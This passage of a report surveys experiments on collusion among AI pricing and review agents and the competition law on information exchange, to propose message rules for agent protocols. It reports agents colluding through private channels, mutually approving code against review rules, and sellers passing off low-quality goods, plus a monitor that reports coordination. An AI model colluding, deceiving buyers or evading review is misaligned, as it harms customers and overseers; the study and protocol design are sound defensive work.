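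Applying the first measure to a market means deciding whose loss counts. In the delivery example, the retailer sends 900 parcels whether it pays €4 or €6 per parcel. The combined gain to the retailer and the delivery firms is €2,700 at either price, so a measure based on that total would show no loss, while one based on the retailer's bill would show a loss of €1,800 a week.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without changing any prompts, to test its effect. They tried 19 models, with ten paired comparisons for each. On average, the channel clearly changed what the agents wrote. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and the average score rose by 0.51, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no detectable average effect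 on what the agents did.

Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for the gap between agents' plans to collude and their actions. The gap appeared even when the researchers told agents to favour their own group. Agents using Kimi-K2-Instruct made such plans and then passed over actions that would have served them better, including when they moved first. GPT-4.1-mini did benefit from its private channel, with an average gain of 2.18 across 50 paired runs (interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers had picked that model because its earlier results were high, so this gain is weak evidence about other models.

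The researchers acknowledge another limit of the experiment, which is that a private channel gives two agents more room to talk as well as secrecy. They also tested a monitor that read the private messages and reported any coordination it found to the whole team. With the monitor, the advantage gained by agents told to favour their own group fell from 3.80 to 0.42. In a market, such reports would have to go to customers or an authority, because showing one seller's pricing plan to all its rivals would help them coordinate.

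Agents in direct competition may use a secret channel more effectively. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 31 rounds of *Liar's Bar*, a bluffing game, in which two agents had accepted an offer of secret communication. They exchanged 1,869 messages, about 60 per round, and used them systematically to coordinate. The analysis shows how agents use a secret channel once they have accepted it, but not how many agents would accept one.

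### An announcement experiment without results

A protocol might let sellers announce their plans in a fixed format instead of free text. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, propose testing this in a simulated online shop. Before listing its products, each seller would either stay silent or tell the other sellers that it plans to be honest, to pass off low-quality products as high-quality, or to sell high-quality products at the price of low-quality ones. The researchers would then measure how often sellers do what they announced and whether they respond to each other's announcements.

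They report predictions for this test but no results. In theory, the announcements should carry no information, because they are free and non-binding. The basic version of the market could not reveal profitable collusion. The platform sets all prices and buyers can afford every product on sale, so one seller's choice does not affect another's profit. The researchers plan a version with scarcer demand, in which sellers would compete for the same customers.

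The paper's results concern deception by GPT-4o sellers. When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers passed off an average of 45.8 low-quality items per run as high quality. In later runs, which included messages about financial pressure and a communication channel between sellers, the figure was between 7.4 and 9.8. This drop can't be attributed to the channel, because the pressure messages were introduced at the same time. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the channel was already open in the first set of runs.

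### What recent models do

The most recent evidence comes from outside markets. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in October on a task where two agents check each other's code. Each agent may approve the other's code only after seeing the complete log of the other's work, but messages are limited to 200 characters and the log never fits. The reward usually favours approval, and Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents approve despite the rule.

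Pairs that had already colluded often continued after being told that rewards had stopped. They colluded in 56 per cent of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100 per cent with DeepSeek and 97 per cent with Gemini. Replacing one agent while rewards continued did not solve the problem. When the new agent used a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. Once rewards had stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair. These figures may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono followed only pairs that had begun to collude within ten rounds.

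In 36 of the 45 pairs, collusion began without an explicit agreement, although the agents could chat, so a filter that looked for agreements would have missed most cases. When Cahyono lifted the message limit to allow complete logs, the agents approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The limit had made it impossible to do the job by the rules. A delivery protocol that left no room for the details of a subcontract could create a similar problem.

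Cahyono also tried GPT-6-Luna in the pricing market of Fish and colleagues and the auction of Agrawal and colleagues. Neither gave a usable test of whether collusion persists, because new agents did not behave competitively by default. High prices after a change might therefore reflect either lasting collusion or just the model's usual pricing.

### How much a channel adds

Closing the message channel would not be enough to keep prices competitive. Two or three agents that see each other's prices can raise them well above the competitive level without exchanging messages. The additional effect of a channel is harder to estimate. In the auction experiment, it added an estimated 3 per cent or so to the price, but the margins of error were wide and every seller could already see every offer. A channel might add more where prices are private, as in the delivery example, because messages would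 then give agents information they could not observe.

Collusion is easier in the simulations than in real markets in some ways and harder in others. It is easier because the agents meet the same few rivals every period, see complete price histories, and have no manager who steps in. The pricing experiments also have no large buyer to play one seller off against another. But a run of 30 or 300 periods gives agents little time to learn, while real pricing agents might meet thousands of times. Greater capability has no obvious effect either. Nakamura and colleagues found that larger models tended to gain less from a private channel than smaller ones, while GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level.

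Prompts are a weak safeguard. Even with Garra's warning, prices were above the competitive level in most runs that used the profit prompt. Cahyono cites an experiment with published rules and sanctions in which a prompt alone was unreliable. A firm can also change its prompt at any time without its rivals or customers knowing.

The largest gap for protocol design is that none of these experiments compares price announcements with free text among AI sellers while keeping everything else the same. Harrington and colleagues made that comparison with human players. A direct test would give the agents for A, B and C the same model, prompt and price data, then allow no messages, a few numerical fields or free text. It would need to record the retailer's bill and the number of parcels carried as well as the price, because the sellers in the auction raised their prices and still earned less.

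## What competition law lets rivals exchange

Courts were deciding which data rival firms may share long before software set prices. In the United States, most of these cases fall under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements between rivals to fix prices are illegal "per se", so the government does not have to prove that customers paid more. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits.

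Because Section 1 requires an agreement, firms that only watch each other's prices and respond do not violate it. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied, which kept prices high without a message channel, probably would not violate it either. Sharing data may be evidence that firms secretly agreed on prices, or the arrangement to share it may itself be the illegal agreement, even if nobody discussed a price. A delivery firm that signs a contract to send its quotes to the hub has made an agreement, so a court could go straight to considering how the exchange affects competition.

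### Four Supreme Court cases

In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), the Supreme Court ruled against 365 producers who together made about a third of the country's hardwood. Each sent its trade association a daily report of every sale, including the price and the buyer's name, and regular figures on production and stocks. The association sent the details back to members every week, and its manager of statistics added letters urging them not to overproduce. The members had no explicit agreement on prices or output, but the majority found that they were acting together. It objected to the detail of the reports and to the manager's advice. It also pointed out that only sellers received these reports, while ordinary market reports reach buyers too.

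Four years later, in *Maple Flooring*, the Court let an association of flooring manufacturers keep sharing data. Its members exchanged average costs, a book of freight rates, and figures on past sales and stocks. By the time of the case, the association's summaries did not link figures to particular members or name customers, and they appeared in trade journals that most buyers read. The Court found no proof of an agreement on prices.

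*Container Corporation* (1969) concerned 18 firms that shipped about 90 per cent of the cardboard boxes in the southeastern United States. When one of them wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked, and the rival usually answered, expecting the same favour later. The requests were irregular, the firms had not agreed to stick to any price, and prices were drifting down as new plants opened. The Court still found a violation. The majority concluded that the answers helped to stabilise prices, because a few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were interchangeable, and buyers chose mainly on price. Of the four cases, this one is closest to messaging between agents. If A's agent opened a task asking what B had quoted the retailer, and B's agent replied, the two firms would be doing what the box makers did.

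In *Gypsum* (1978), makers of plasterboard had phoned each other to check the discounts that customers said rivals were offering. They argued that they needed to check because the law on price discrimination let them give one customer a discount to meet a rival's price. The Court rejected that excuse but held that the criminal convictions could not stand, because the trial judge had told the jury to presume criminal intent if the calls affected prices. It added that exchanging price data is not always illegal and can make a market more competitive. It said judges should consider the industry's structure and the nature of the information, and that exchanges of current prices are the most likely to do harm.

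### The safety zone and its withdrawal

These cases gave firms factors to weigh but no numerical thresholds. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal competition authorities, set some in a 1996 policy statement on health care. They said they would not normally challenge surveys run by a third party that fell within a "safety zone". According to the law firm WSGR, a survey needed at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25 per cent of the data, and the data had to be at least three months old and statistically aggregated. Firms in many other industries adopted the same thresholds.

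Both authorities withdrew the statement in 2023. Doha Mekki, then a senior Justice Department official, argued that algorithms could extract useful information about competitors from data that the old rules treated as stale or safely combined. In December 2024 the authorities also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began a joint public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026).

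The authorities were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new version should address. The question suggests that no draft was out for comment yet. Several experts wanted safe harbours back. One accepted that fixed numbers might no longer suit more complex arrangements but still wanted standards that would help firms judge their risk. Another asked for the authorities' views on third-party pricing algorithms, especially those that use non-public data from several rivals.

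### How the Agri Stats reports worked

The most detailed recent evidence on a data hub comes from the government's case against Agri Stats, an Indiana firm that collected data from the largest US processors of chicken, pork and turkey. The Justice Department sued in September 2023, and six states joined. They treated the information exchange as a violation in itself, a theory that WilmerHale says authorities rarely pursue. Agri Stats settled in May 2026 without admitting anything, so what follows is the government's account.

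According to the complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register (2026), a specialist spent two or three weeks connecting a new subscriber's accounting system to Agri Stats. The processor could then easily send its internal ledgers, including the buyer, price and quantity for every sale. Agri Stats audited the data, converted it into common units and gave each product a code based on details such as cut, weight and packaging, so that each processor could compare its prices with its rivals' prices for the most similar products. Some product categories had only two sellers.

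Agri Stats sent the results back to processors in books of reports, many of which named the participating companies and facilities. Weekly reports covered the previous week, and monthly reports contained data that was 30 to 60 days old. According to the US Department of Justice, a sales report compared a processor's price for a product with the national average and the average in the top quarter. The report also showed how much more the processor would earn at each of those prices and how the processor ranked against other sellers. Agri Stats consultants then went through the figures with processors and pointed out products or customers to consider for price rises. Individual consultants often advised several competitors at once.

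A similar report for firm A might show that it quoted €4.20 when the average was €4.60, that it was the cheapest of the three, and that 900 parcels at the average price would have brought in another €360. A would then have good reason to quote a higher price the following week, even if it had never discussed prices with B or C.

The complaint also describes how processors used information on output. In 2009 the chief executive of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that increasing production made no sense because Agri Stats data showed that nobody else planned to. Some processors based executives' bonuses on profit margins relative to those of competitors. This gives executives less reason to cut prices to win sales, because lower margins can reduce their bonuses even if total profit rises.

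### Five features that raise the risk

The US Department of Justice identifies four features of an information exchange that make it easier for firms to observe each other, and discusses unequal access as a separate problem. The Agri Stats reports had all four features, and access to them was unequal.

Prices are the most obvious competitively sensitive information, but costs and output are also sensitive because they help a firm predict what its rivals will charge. Granular data, such as figures for one company, customer or product, is usually riskier to share than an industry total. But the department treats granularity as a spectrum and warns that averages and anonymous data can also be dangerous.

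Recency is also a matter of degree, and how quickly data goes out of date depends on the market. Data that is several months old may still describe current conditions if contracts run for six months or a year. For the delivery firms, which quote every week, a price from last month would be much less useful than one from last Monday.

Reliable data can help rivals collude. Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems, audited it and required processors to report on all their facilities, which made it hard for anyone to cheat by hiding sales. But customers and honest planners also benefit from accurate data, so a protocol designer cannot make an exchange safe by making it less reliable without also making it less useful to them.

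The fifth feature was one-sided access. Agri Stats required processors to contribute data to receive its reports, and it refused to sell the reports to grocery stores, restaurants, farmers or workers. A processor could therefore see that it was charging less than its rivals, but a supermarket had no comparable way to learn that it was paying more than other buyers. Opening the reports to buyers would help them negotiate, but processors could still use the reports to monitor each other.

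Sharing information can also weaken competition without collusion. Sharing efficient production methods can help weaker firms catch up, but the department notes that it can reduce the reward for inventing such methods.

### Evidence of harm and the company's defence

Marc Rysman, an economist working for the government, studied what chicken processors did after receiving sales reports. In a competitive market, unusually high prices should fall about as often as unusually low prices rise, other things being equal. Rysman found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product marked as cheap as to lower the price of one marked as expensive. This supports testimony in the complaint from executives at some of the largest processors, who could not remember using the reports to cut prices and gain market share. General inflation could also make price rises more common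 than cuts, so the result depends partly on how well the analysis allowed for it.

Rysman also measured what happened when reporting stopped or started, after allowing for other influences on prices:

| Change in reporting | Estimated change in price |
|---|---|
| Pork processors stopped taking part | Fell by up to 14.7% |
| Turkey processors stopped taking part | Fell by up to 13.6% |
| Bacon reporting began | Rose by over 20% |
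| Bacon reporting ended | Fell by about 8.6% |

These effects are large, and the bacon results are especially interesting because prices moved in opposite directions when reporting began and ended. The pork and turkey results are harder to interpret because Agri Stats paused those reports in late 2019 over private lawsuits, which may also have made processors more cautious about other contact with rivals. The pandemic then disrupted meat markets soon afterwards. The case settled before a court could test the estimates at trial.

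Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market. According to WilmerHale, the company also said its reports did not disclose actual prices or production volumes, and compared them with ordinary benchmarking studies that help firms become more efficient. Its president, Eric Scholer, said the reports had helped chicken producers expand production and reduce costs, according to Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026). In February, the Minnesota judge refused to rule for the company without a trial, finding that "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026).

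A judge in Illinois reached a different conclusion about similar evidence in July. In private lawsuits over turkey prices from 2010 to 2016, buyers argued that exchanging information through a benchmarking firm was illegal in itself. A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment And Sends Turkey Price-Fixing Claims* (2026) explains that he rejected this claim against all five processors that had asked him to. He found no evidence that they had used the firm's reports as the buyers suggested, for example to monitor each other's output or find opportunities to raise prices. He also rejected the theory that the benchmarking firm had organised an agreement among them, because the firm had neither induced them to change prices nor assured them that others would follow.

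The buyers' separate claim that processors had agreed to cut supply survived against three of the five. The evidence included direct communications about production plans and internal documents that mentioned "industry discipline". Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* describes another order over turkey prices, which let some buyers take claims against Tyson and another company to trial. The July ruling matters for a hub because US plaintiffs may have to prove that shared data harmed competition, not just that firms could have misused it.

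### What the settlement requires

The proposed judgment in the Federal Register treats prices more strictly than other data. Its main terms are as follows:

- Agri Stats must stop offering its sales reports. It may not report non-public prices for chicken, pork or turkey, even as anonymous averages, except within certain profit calculations or when it returns a processor's own data.
- For costs, output and labour, it may generally report only totals, averages and averages for each quartile, or quarter of the contributors. It may tell a processor which quartile it is in, but not its rank, who else contributed or how many contributors there were.
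- When a report covers at least half of US sales in its segment, each total or average needs data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70 per cent of the report's data. Each quartile average needs at least three facilities.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average. If it reflects a production decision, such as how many breeder chicks to place on farms, at least 90 days must have passed since the decision.
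- Anyone in the United States may buy the reports. Agri Stats may require processors to contribute data in return, but not other buyers, who pay no more than the average price for processors with a single plant.

The 45-day rule works by calendar month, so Agri Stats may release February's data on 1 April, when the oldest figures are 59 days old and the newest 32. As exceptions to the restrictions, Agri Stats may share anonymous animal feed data from individual contributors, and it may limit some performance measures to contributors, if the animals are no longer in production.

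WSGR observes that the rules resemble the 1996 safety zone but with looser thresholds. Neither set of rules would accommodate the delivery firms' Monday index:

| | 1996 safety zone | Agri Stats cost and output reports | Monday index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | At least 5 | At least 3 if the report covers half of US sales | 3 |
| Largest share of data | 25% | 70% if the report covers half of US sales | 33% |
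| Age of data | At least 3 months | 45 days on average, 90 for production decisions | About a week |
| Non-public prices | Allowed within the limits above | Not allowed | Included |
| Access for customers | Not required | Required | Provided |

The index would fail the safety zone's tests for the number of contributors, their shares and the age of the data. It would have enough contributors for the Agri Stats rules, but its prices would be too recent, even if they were a month older.

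An Agri Stats subsidiary, Express Markets, may keep selling chicken price reports that are more aggregated than the banned sales reports. The Justice Department said these were not the focus of the case because they were less detailed and available to everyone. Express Markets may add a product category if at least five processors make the product, none accounts for more than half of US sales, and three meat buyers have asked for it. Alternatively, the government can approve a new category on the recommendation of the court-appointed monitor. Express Markets may not compare an individual processor's prices with those in its reports, because that would recreate the banned sales reports.

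Public price reports also carry risk. In June the Justice Department (2026) accused three egg producers of coordinating their bids on spot markets to inflate the daily price quotations of Urner Barry, a market reporting company. They allegedly agreed to submit many bids, to have several producers bid so that demand looked widespread, and to concentrate the bids in the hours before publication. Billions of eggs a year sell at prices based on these quotations. The department filed proposed settlements with the lawsuit. A price index may therefore need protection from the sellers whose bids or prices go into it, even if buyers can read it.

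### Objections and the state of the case

Critics thought the government had given up too much. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, called the settlement "a slap on the wrist" in the group's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) and argued that small changes could not fix such an entrenched cartel. Processors that took part accounted for more than 90 per cent of US sales of broiler chicken and turkey and 80 per cent of pork. An antitrust lawyer quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* (2026) predicted even higher meat prices.

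The American Economic Liberties Project objects that Agri Stats would be allowed to keep issuing sales reports, but the proposed judgment orders it to stop. The group also calls the commitment not to give pricing advice unenforceable. A court could punish a breach as contempt, and the ban on reporting prices extends to meetings and phone calls. However, consultants may still meet competing processors, and enforcement would depend on someone finding out what they said.

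A more convincing objection is that processors could avoid the ban, which covers only non-public data, by posting their prices on a website. Buyers would then see the prices too, which would end the unequal access, but rivals could detect a price cut even more easily.

The settlement needs a judge's approval under the Tunney Act, which requires a public comment period and a finding that the settlement is in the public interest. The notice appeared on 5 June 2026, so the 60-day comment period ended in early August. Under an interim order of 18 May, Agri Stats must follow the terms until the court enters the judgment or finally rejects it. The judgment would last ten years but could end after seven, and a monitor would check compliance for up to seven years.

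### Why copying a settlement gives no immunity

A hub that copied the Agri Stats terms would still be open to legal challenge. The judgment settles a case against one company, and its terms depend on that company's business, the evidence against it and both sides' wish to avoid a trial. It binds only Agri Stats and those who act with it after receiving notice of the judgment. The judge who reviews it decides only whether the settlement as a whole falls within a broad range that serves the public interest, not whether every permitted report is lawful.

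The settlement does not protect even Agri Stats from private lawsuits, in which injured buyers can recover three times their losses. The US Department of Justice states that the settlement neither helps nor hinders such suits. The 1996 safety zone did not bind private plaintiffs or courts either, but every firm could use it to see what the authorities would normally leave alone, and other firms cannot rely on a settlement with one hub in the same way.

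The authorities have also argued against treating old or combined data as automatically safe. According to an article on Mondaq, the Justice Department intervened in private litigation over frozen potato products to argue that courts should ask whether an exchange would tend to suppress competition, even if the data is aggregated, anonymous or backward-looking. Protocol designers can start from the settlement's numbers, but they would have to justify them for their own market.

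### When the hub recommends a price

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Before its settlement, landlords gave it non-public lease information, and the software used data from competing buildings to recommend rents. WSGR contrasts this with Agri Stats, whose subscribers received pooled data and analysed it themselves. When a hub recommends prices, one rival's data can influence what another charges even if the other never sees it.

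The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and reached a settlement in November 2025, which a court approved in May 2026. The settlement distinguishes the data that trains a model from the data the model uses at run time, when it recommends a rent for a particular flat. At run time, the software can use the landlord's own data and public information, but not competitors' non-public data.

The training rules are looser. A model may learn from competitors' non-public data that is at least 12 months old, but not from data on active leases. RealPage also may not use models that estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. Without that limit, a model could learn how rents behave in one neighbourhood from a few competing buildings and apply what it learned to each of them, even without using any rival's current rents. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited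 price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

Suppose the delivery hub recommended quotes instead of publishing an index. Under similar rules, it could not use B's and C's quotes from last week to advise A. It could train its model on their quotes from more than a year ago, but could not tailor the model to the one city where they compete. These limits would stop the direct flow of current data, but a model trained on a period of high prices could still learn that undercutting is less profitable and advise all three firms against it.

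The Justice Department's settlement with the landlord LivCor, another defendant in the RealPage litigation, defines competitively sensitive information broadly. The definition covers past, present or future non-public data about a property that someone could reasonably use to work out rental supply, demand or prices, even if the data is useful only when combined with data from other properties. It also covers pricing strategies and a landlord's settings in the pricing software. For the delivery firms, an equivalent definition would include spare van capacity and probably the instructions in a pricing agent's prompt, since these can determine how aggressively the agent competes.

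The department used an even broader definition in its 2022 case against Cargill and other meat processors over wage data. According to WSGR, it covered non-public information relevant to "at least one dimension of competition", including price, cost, quality and innovation. A broad definition is harder to evade than a list of banned fields, but software cannot easily apply it to a message.

Some states have gone further than individual settlements and passed laws on pricing algorithms. Since January 2026, California has banned using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement that restrains trade, and coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The term covers any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It is not limited to housing or to non-public data, so it could include a shared tool for delivery quotes.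 New York's law, in force since December 2025, is narrower and targets algorithms that coordinate residential rents among landlords.

### The European approach

European Union law bans anti-competitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Some conduct is a restriction "by object", meaning it is harmful enough by nature that an authority need not prove its effects. Exchanging information can be a restriction by object even outside a wider cartel, so the European rules are stricter than the US rule of reason for some kinds of data.

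*T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) concerned a single meeting in June 2001, at which the five Dutch mobile network operators discussed reducing the payments that dealers received for selling certain phone subscriptions. The EU's Court of Justice held that an exchange can be a restriction by object if it is capable of removing uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of a planned change, even if the change is to dealer payments and not consumer prices. One meeting could be enough, and the law presumes that a firm that stays active in the market takes account of what it learned unless it proves otherwise. If the law attributes an agent's messages to the firm that runs it, a single message about next week's quotes could put both delivery firms at risk.

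*Banco BPN* (2024) concerned Portuguese banks that had long shared the interest margins they planned to charge on loans and each bank's lending volumes for the previous month. The Court held that an exchange of information can be a restriction by object, even without proof of price fixing, if the information is confidential and strategic and reveals how competitors intend to behave. The planned margins fitted this description more clearly than the past volumes did.

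The European Commission applies the same approach in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it assesses cooperation between competitors. It lists exchanges of current prices, future pricing intentions and future capacity among the likely restrictions by object. The guidelines also cover data passed through a third party, including a shared pricing tool, and one-way disclosures that a competitor accepts. The Commission had already sought commitments from container shipping lines over their public announcements of price increases, so a message can raise competition concerns even if it is public.

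For other exchanges, the Commission considers what information firms share, how they share it and the market they compete in. It sets no minimum number of contributors and no fixed age after which data becomes harmless. Data counts as genuinely public only if customers and competitors outside the exchange can obtain it as easily as the participants.

The delivery firms' index averages past quotes, so an authority would probably have to examine its effects. The retailer's access to the index would count in its favour. But the market has only three sellers, their service is identical, and each new average arrives in time to influence the next round of quotes, all of which would count against the index.

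## Which message types to allow between agents

Competition authorities usually judge an exchange of data after it happens, by studying the market and what the firms did. A protocol has to accept or reject each message before delivery, so it needs simpler tests. It can sort most messages the delivery firms' agents might send by four criteria: who receives the message, whether it concerns the past, present or future, whether it commits the sender, and whether a customer can act on it.

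A's quote of €4.20 gives the retailer a current price that A must honor until Friday and at which the retailer can place an order. When A tells B "we go to €6 on Monday", it describes a future price that A is not bound to charge and that no one can order at. Other messages have features of both. For example, the retailer needs to know whether A has enough vans for 900 parcels, but B could use the same information to judge how hard A is likely to compete.

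| Message | Legitimate use | Use to a cartel | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding quote | Lets the buyer compare and order | Reveals price cuts if rivals see it | Send only to the buyer, who can accept it at once |
| List price | Saves small customers from asking | Gives rivals a common target and makes buyers expect high prices | Allow if any customer can order at that price now |
| Stock and capacity | Shows whether a seller can fill an order | Helps rivals limit output and judge who could start a price war | Answer a buyer's request for a specific quantity, but publish no totals or plans |
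| Delivery status | Tells the customer where a parcel is | Reveals volumes and who serves whom | Send only to the customer and the firms handling that parcel |
| Costs | Supports contracts that tie the price to, say, fuel | Helps rivals predict prices and agree on one | Send to a buyer whose contract needs them, never to a rival |
| Customer identities | Needed to deliver the goods | Helps rivals share out customers and target punishment | Give a rival only the addresses for a job it has taken on |
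| Planned price | Helps customers budget | Lets rivals negotiate a rise without losing sales | Reject, and let the seller offer a contract for later delivery |
| Conditional statement, such as "I will match" | Promises a buyer a lower price | Tells a rival that it can safely raise prices | Allow in a private offer, reject wherever rivals can read it |

The rows without prices matter too. The law firm Steptoe warns that AI tools fed with rivals' confidential data could steer firms towards separate customers or territories, or towards producing less. If A's agent knew which shops B served, it could avoid selling to them without discussing price.

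### Offers and announcements

The most useful distinction in the table is between an offer that a customer can accept now and an announcement that the sender can withdraw. Suppose all three delivery firms quote €5, so each earns €300 a week above its normal return. If A raises its real quote to €6 and the others stay at €5, A loses the order and the extra €300. If A instead announces €6 for next month and the others do not follow, it can cancel the increase before it takes effect. A can therefore find out what its rivals would do without risking orders, and the retailer cannot hold A to the announcement.

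A binding offer is better than an announcement for a customer who wants to plan ahead. For example, A could offer to carry parcels in March for €4.80 each if the retailer accepts by Friday. The offer concerns future deliveries, but the retailer can act on it today and A has to honour it.

### The airline fare case

The US government's case against eight airlines shows how firms can negotiate through announcements. The airlines sent their fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which they owned, and ATP distributed the fares to other airlines and to the reservation systems travel agents used. An airline could attach a first ticket date, when a fare would go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it would end, but neither date was binding.

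The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) explains how the airlines allegedly used these dates. One airline would file higher fares with a future first ticket date. Others agreed by filing the same fares with the same date, or made a counterproposal by filing different ones. The airlines kept postponing the date, often for several weeks, until all the significant carriers had agreed, and then the fares rose together. Airlines used footnote codes to show which fares they wanted to treat as a package.

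Airlines could also use the same fields to make threats. In April 1989 American Airlines offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended them to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta but gave the fares a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the same fares, with the same code and date, for flights between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

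The government identified more than fifty such agreements. Its expert estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in 29 of the 400 markets it affected. The airlines settled without a trial, so no court tested these figures.

The ticket dates were of little use to passengers. They were wrong 54 per cent of the time, and 28 per cent of the time a fare was still on sale at least 15 days after its supposed end. Travel agents could not see the patterns that the airlines' software detected, because their screens showed only one market at a time and left out the footnote codes.

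### Container shipping announcements

Container shipping lines did something similar in public. Between 2009 and 2015 they regularly announced price increases on routes from Asia to Europe, stating only the amount, the route and the starting date. The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) lists one round in which 14 lines announced increases between 26 September and 25 October 2012. All the increases were to take effect on 1 November and were between $500 and $550 per standard container.

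EU law already treats an exchange of future pricing intentions as a likely restriction by object. The Commission was concerned here that a shipping line could announce a price increase, see whether others followed, and postpone or cancel it if they did not. Customers could not compare prices, because an increase of $500 does not reveal the total price, and they could not rely on an announced increase that the line might revise.

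Duquesne and Brosse, in *Pro-competitive rationale of public price announcements*, make the opposing case that announcements can inform customers and other suppliers about changing market conditions. The shipping announcements fit that description poorly, because the lines made seven to twelve rounds of them a year and never announced a decrease, although prices were often falling.

Both cases ended in settlements that restricted certain messages and left the firms free to set their own prices:

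| | US airlines, 1994 | EU container shipping, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | First ticket dates, most last ticket dates, other details of planned fares, fares filed only to send a message, and codes that link fares | Announcements that give only the amount or percentage of a change |
| Allowed on conditions | Last ticket dates for sales advertised to consumers or matching a rival's sale, and general statements about future fares | Prices that include the main charges, appear no more than 31 days ahead and bind the line as a maximum |
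| Left outside the rules | Negotiated prices, coupons and talks needed to set joint fares | Negotiations with identified customers, and messages to customers with a rate agreement on the route |
| Duration | Ten years | Three years |

The airlines could still sell a winter flight in summer, because a passenger could buy it immediately. A protocol should therefore have separate fields for when a customer can accept an offer and when the service takes place. The customer should be able to accept an offer as soon as it arrives, even if the service date is later.

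However, even the service date can carry a proposal. In 2004, American Airlines paid a $3 million penalty after publishing a fare with stricter advance-purchase rules that applied only to travel from a future date, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004). Limiting the fare to future travel meant little to consumers and greatly reduced American's risk of losing passengers to airlines without the stricter rules. American called the matter a "technical dispute" and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Breaking Travel News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*. It would be sensible for the delivery firms to accept only collection dates within the period for which customers normally book.

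A binding maximum price also protects less against coordination than it seems to. One shippers' association told the Commission that published prices were far above what customers paid, and that shipping lines might still use them to coordinate. The Commission thought such coordination unlikely, because customers could make informed decisions and most lines did not publish full prices. But if A publishes a maximum of €6.50 while quoting €4.60 in private, it risks no sales and still shows B and C a possible target price.

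High list prices can also affect buyers directly. *Collusion Through Coordination of Announcements* (Harrington and Ye, 2019) models sellers who coordinate on high list prices but set their own final prices. Buyers take the high list prices as a sign that sellers' costs are high and bargain less hard, so final prices rise. A protocol could allow a list price only for services that customers regularly buy at that price. A gateway that handles the orders could check this.

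Restricting messages may not keep prices down for long. *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller, 2010) compared markets the case was more likely to affect with those it was less likely to affect. Fares fell during the investigation but rose after the settlement, and the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. The airlines could still see and respond to each other's current fares, as the AI sellers did in the pricing experiments.

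### Promises to follow a rival

A conditional statement can be more useful to a rival than a planned price, because it reduces the main risk of raising a price first, which is that the others will not follow. Suppose A considers raising its quote from €5 to €6 for a week. A earns €300 more if B and C match the increase and loses €300 if they do not, so the increase is worth trying only if A thinks the chance of a match is above 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, A would lose €120 on average. If B and C say that they will follow and A now puts the chance at 90 per cent, it can expect to gain €240 on average.

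Delta made much the same calculation in 2008, when it was considering a fee for the first checked bag. According to Harrington's *Collusion in Plain Sight*, Delta first put the chance that its rival AirTran would match the fee at 50 per cent and expected to lose $46 million. AirTran's chief executive then told investors that his airline preferred to follow and would strongly consider a fee if Delta introduced one. Delta raised its estimate to 90 per cent, now expected a small profit, and introduced the fee. A week later, AirTran announced the same $15 fee with the same starting date. The courts ruled for the airlines because the two might have acted independently. Harrington disputes that conclusion.

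Firms can also offer to lead a price increase. In 2004 Valassis, one of two US suppliers of newspaper coupon booklets, told investors that it would raise its price to $6 and stop trying to gain market share, but would return to its old strategy if its rival kept pursuing Valassis's customers. Harrington proposes treating an announcement as an invitation to collude if it makes the firm's conduct depend on something a competitor can predictably influence, and if acting on it would restrain trade. A message schema can apply a simpler version of this test by leaving out any field that refers to a rival's future conduct.

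A promise to a customer needs different treatment. The retailer may benefit if A promises to match any lower quote. But if all three firms quote €6 and publish such promises, B has no reason to undercut them, because a quote of €5.99 would leave it with the same 300 parcels and reduce its profit from €600 to €597. If A makes the promise only in its private offer, B cannot be sure that A will match a lower quote, so it still has a reason to try one.

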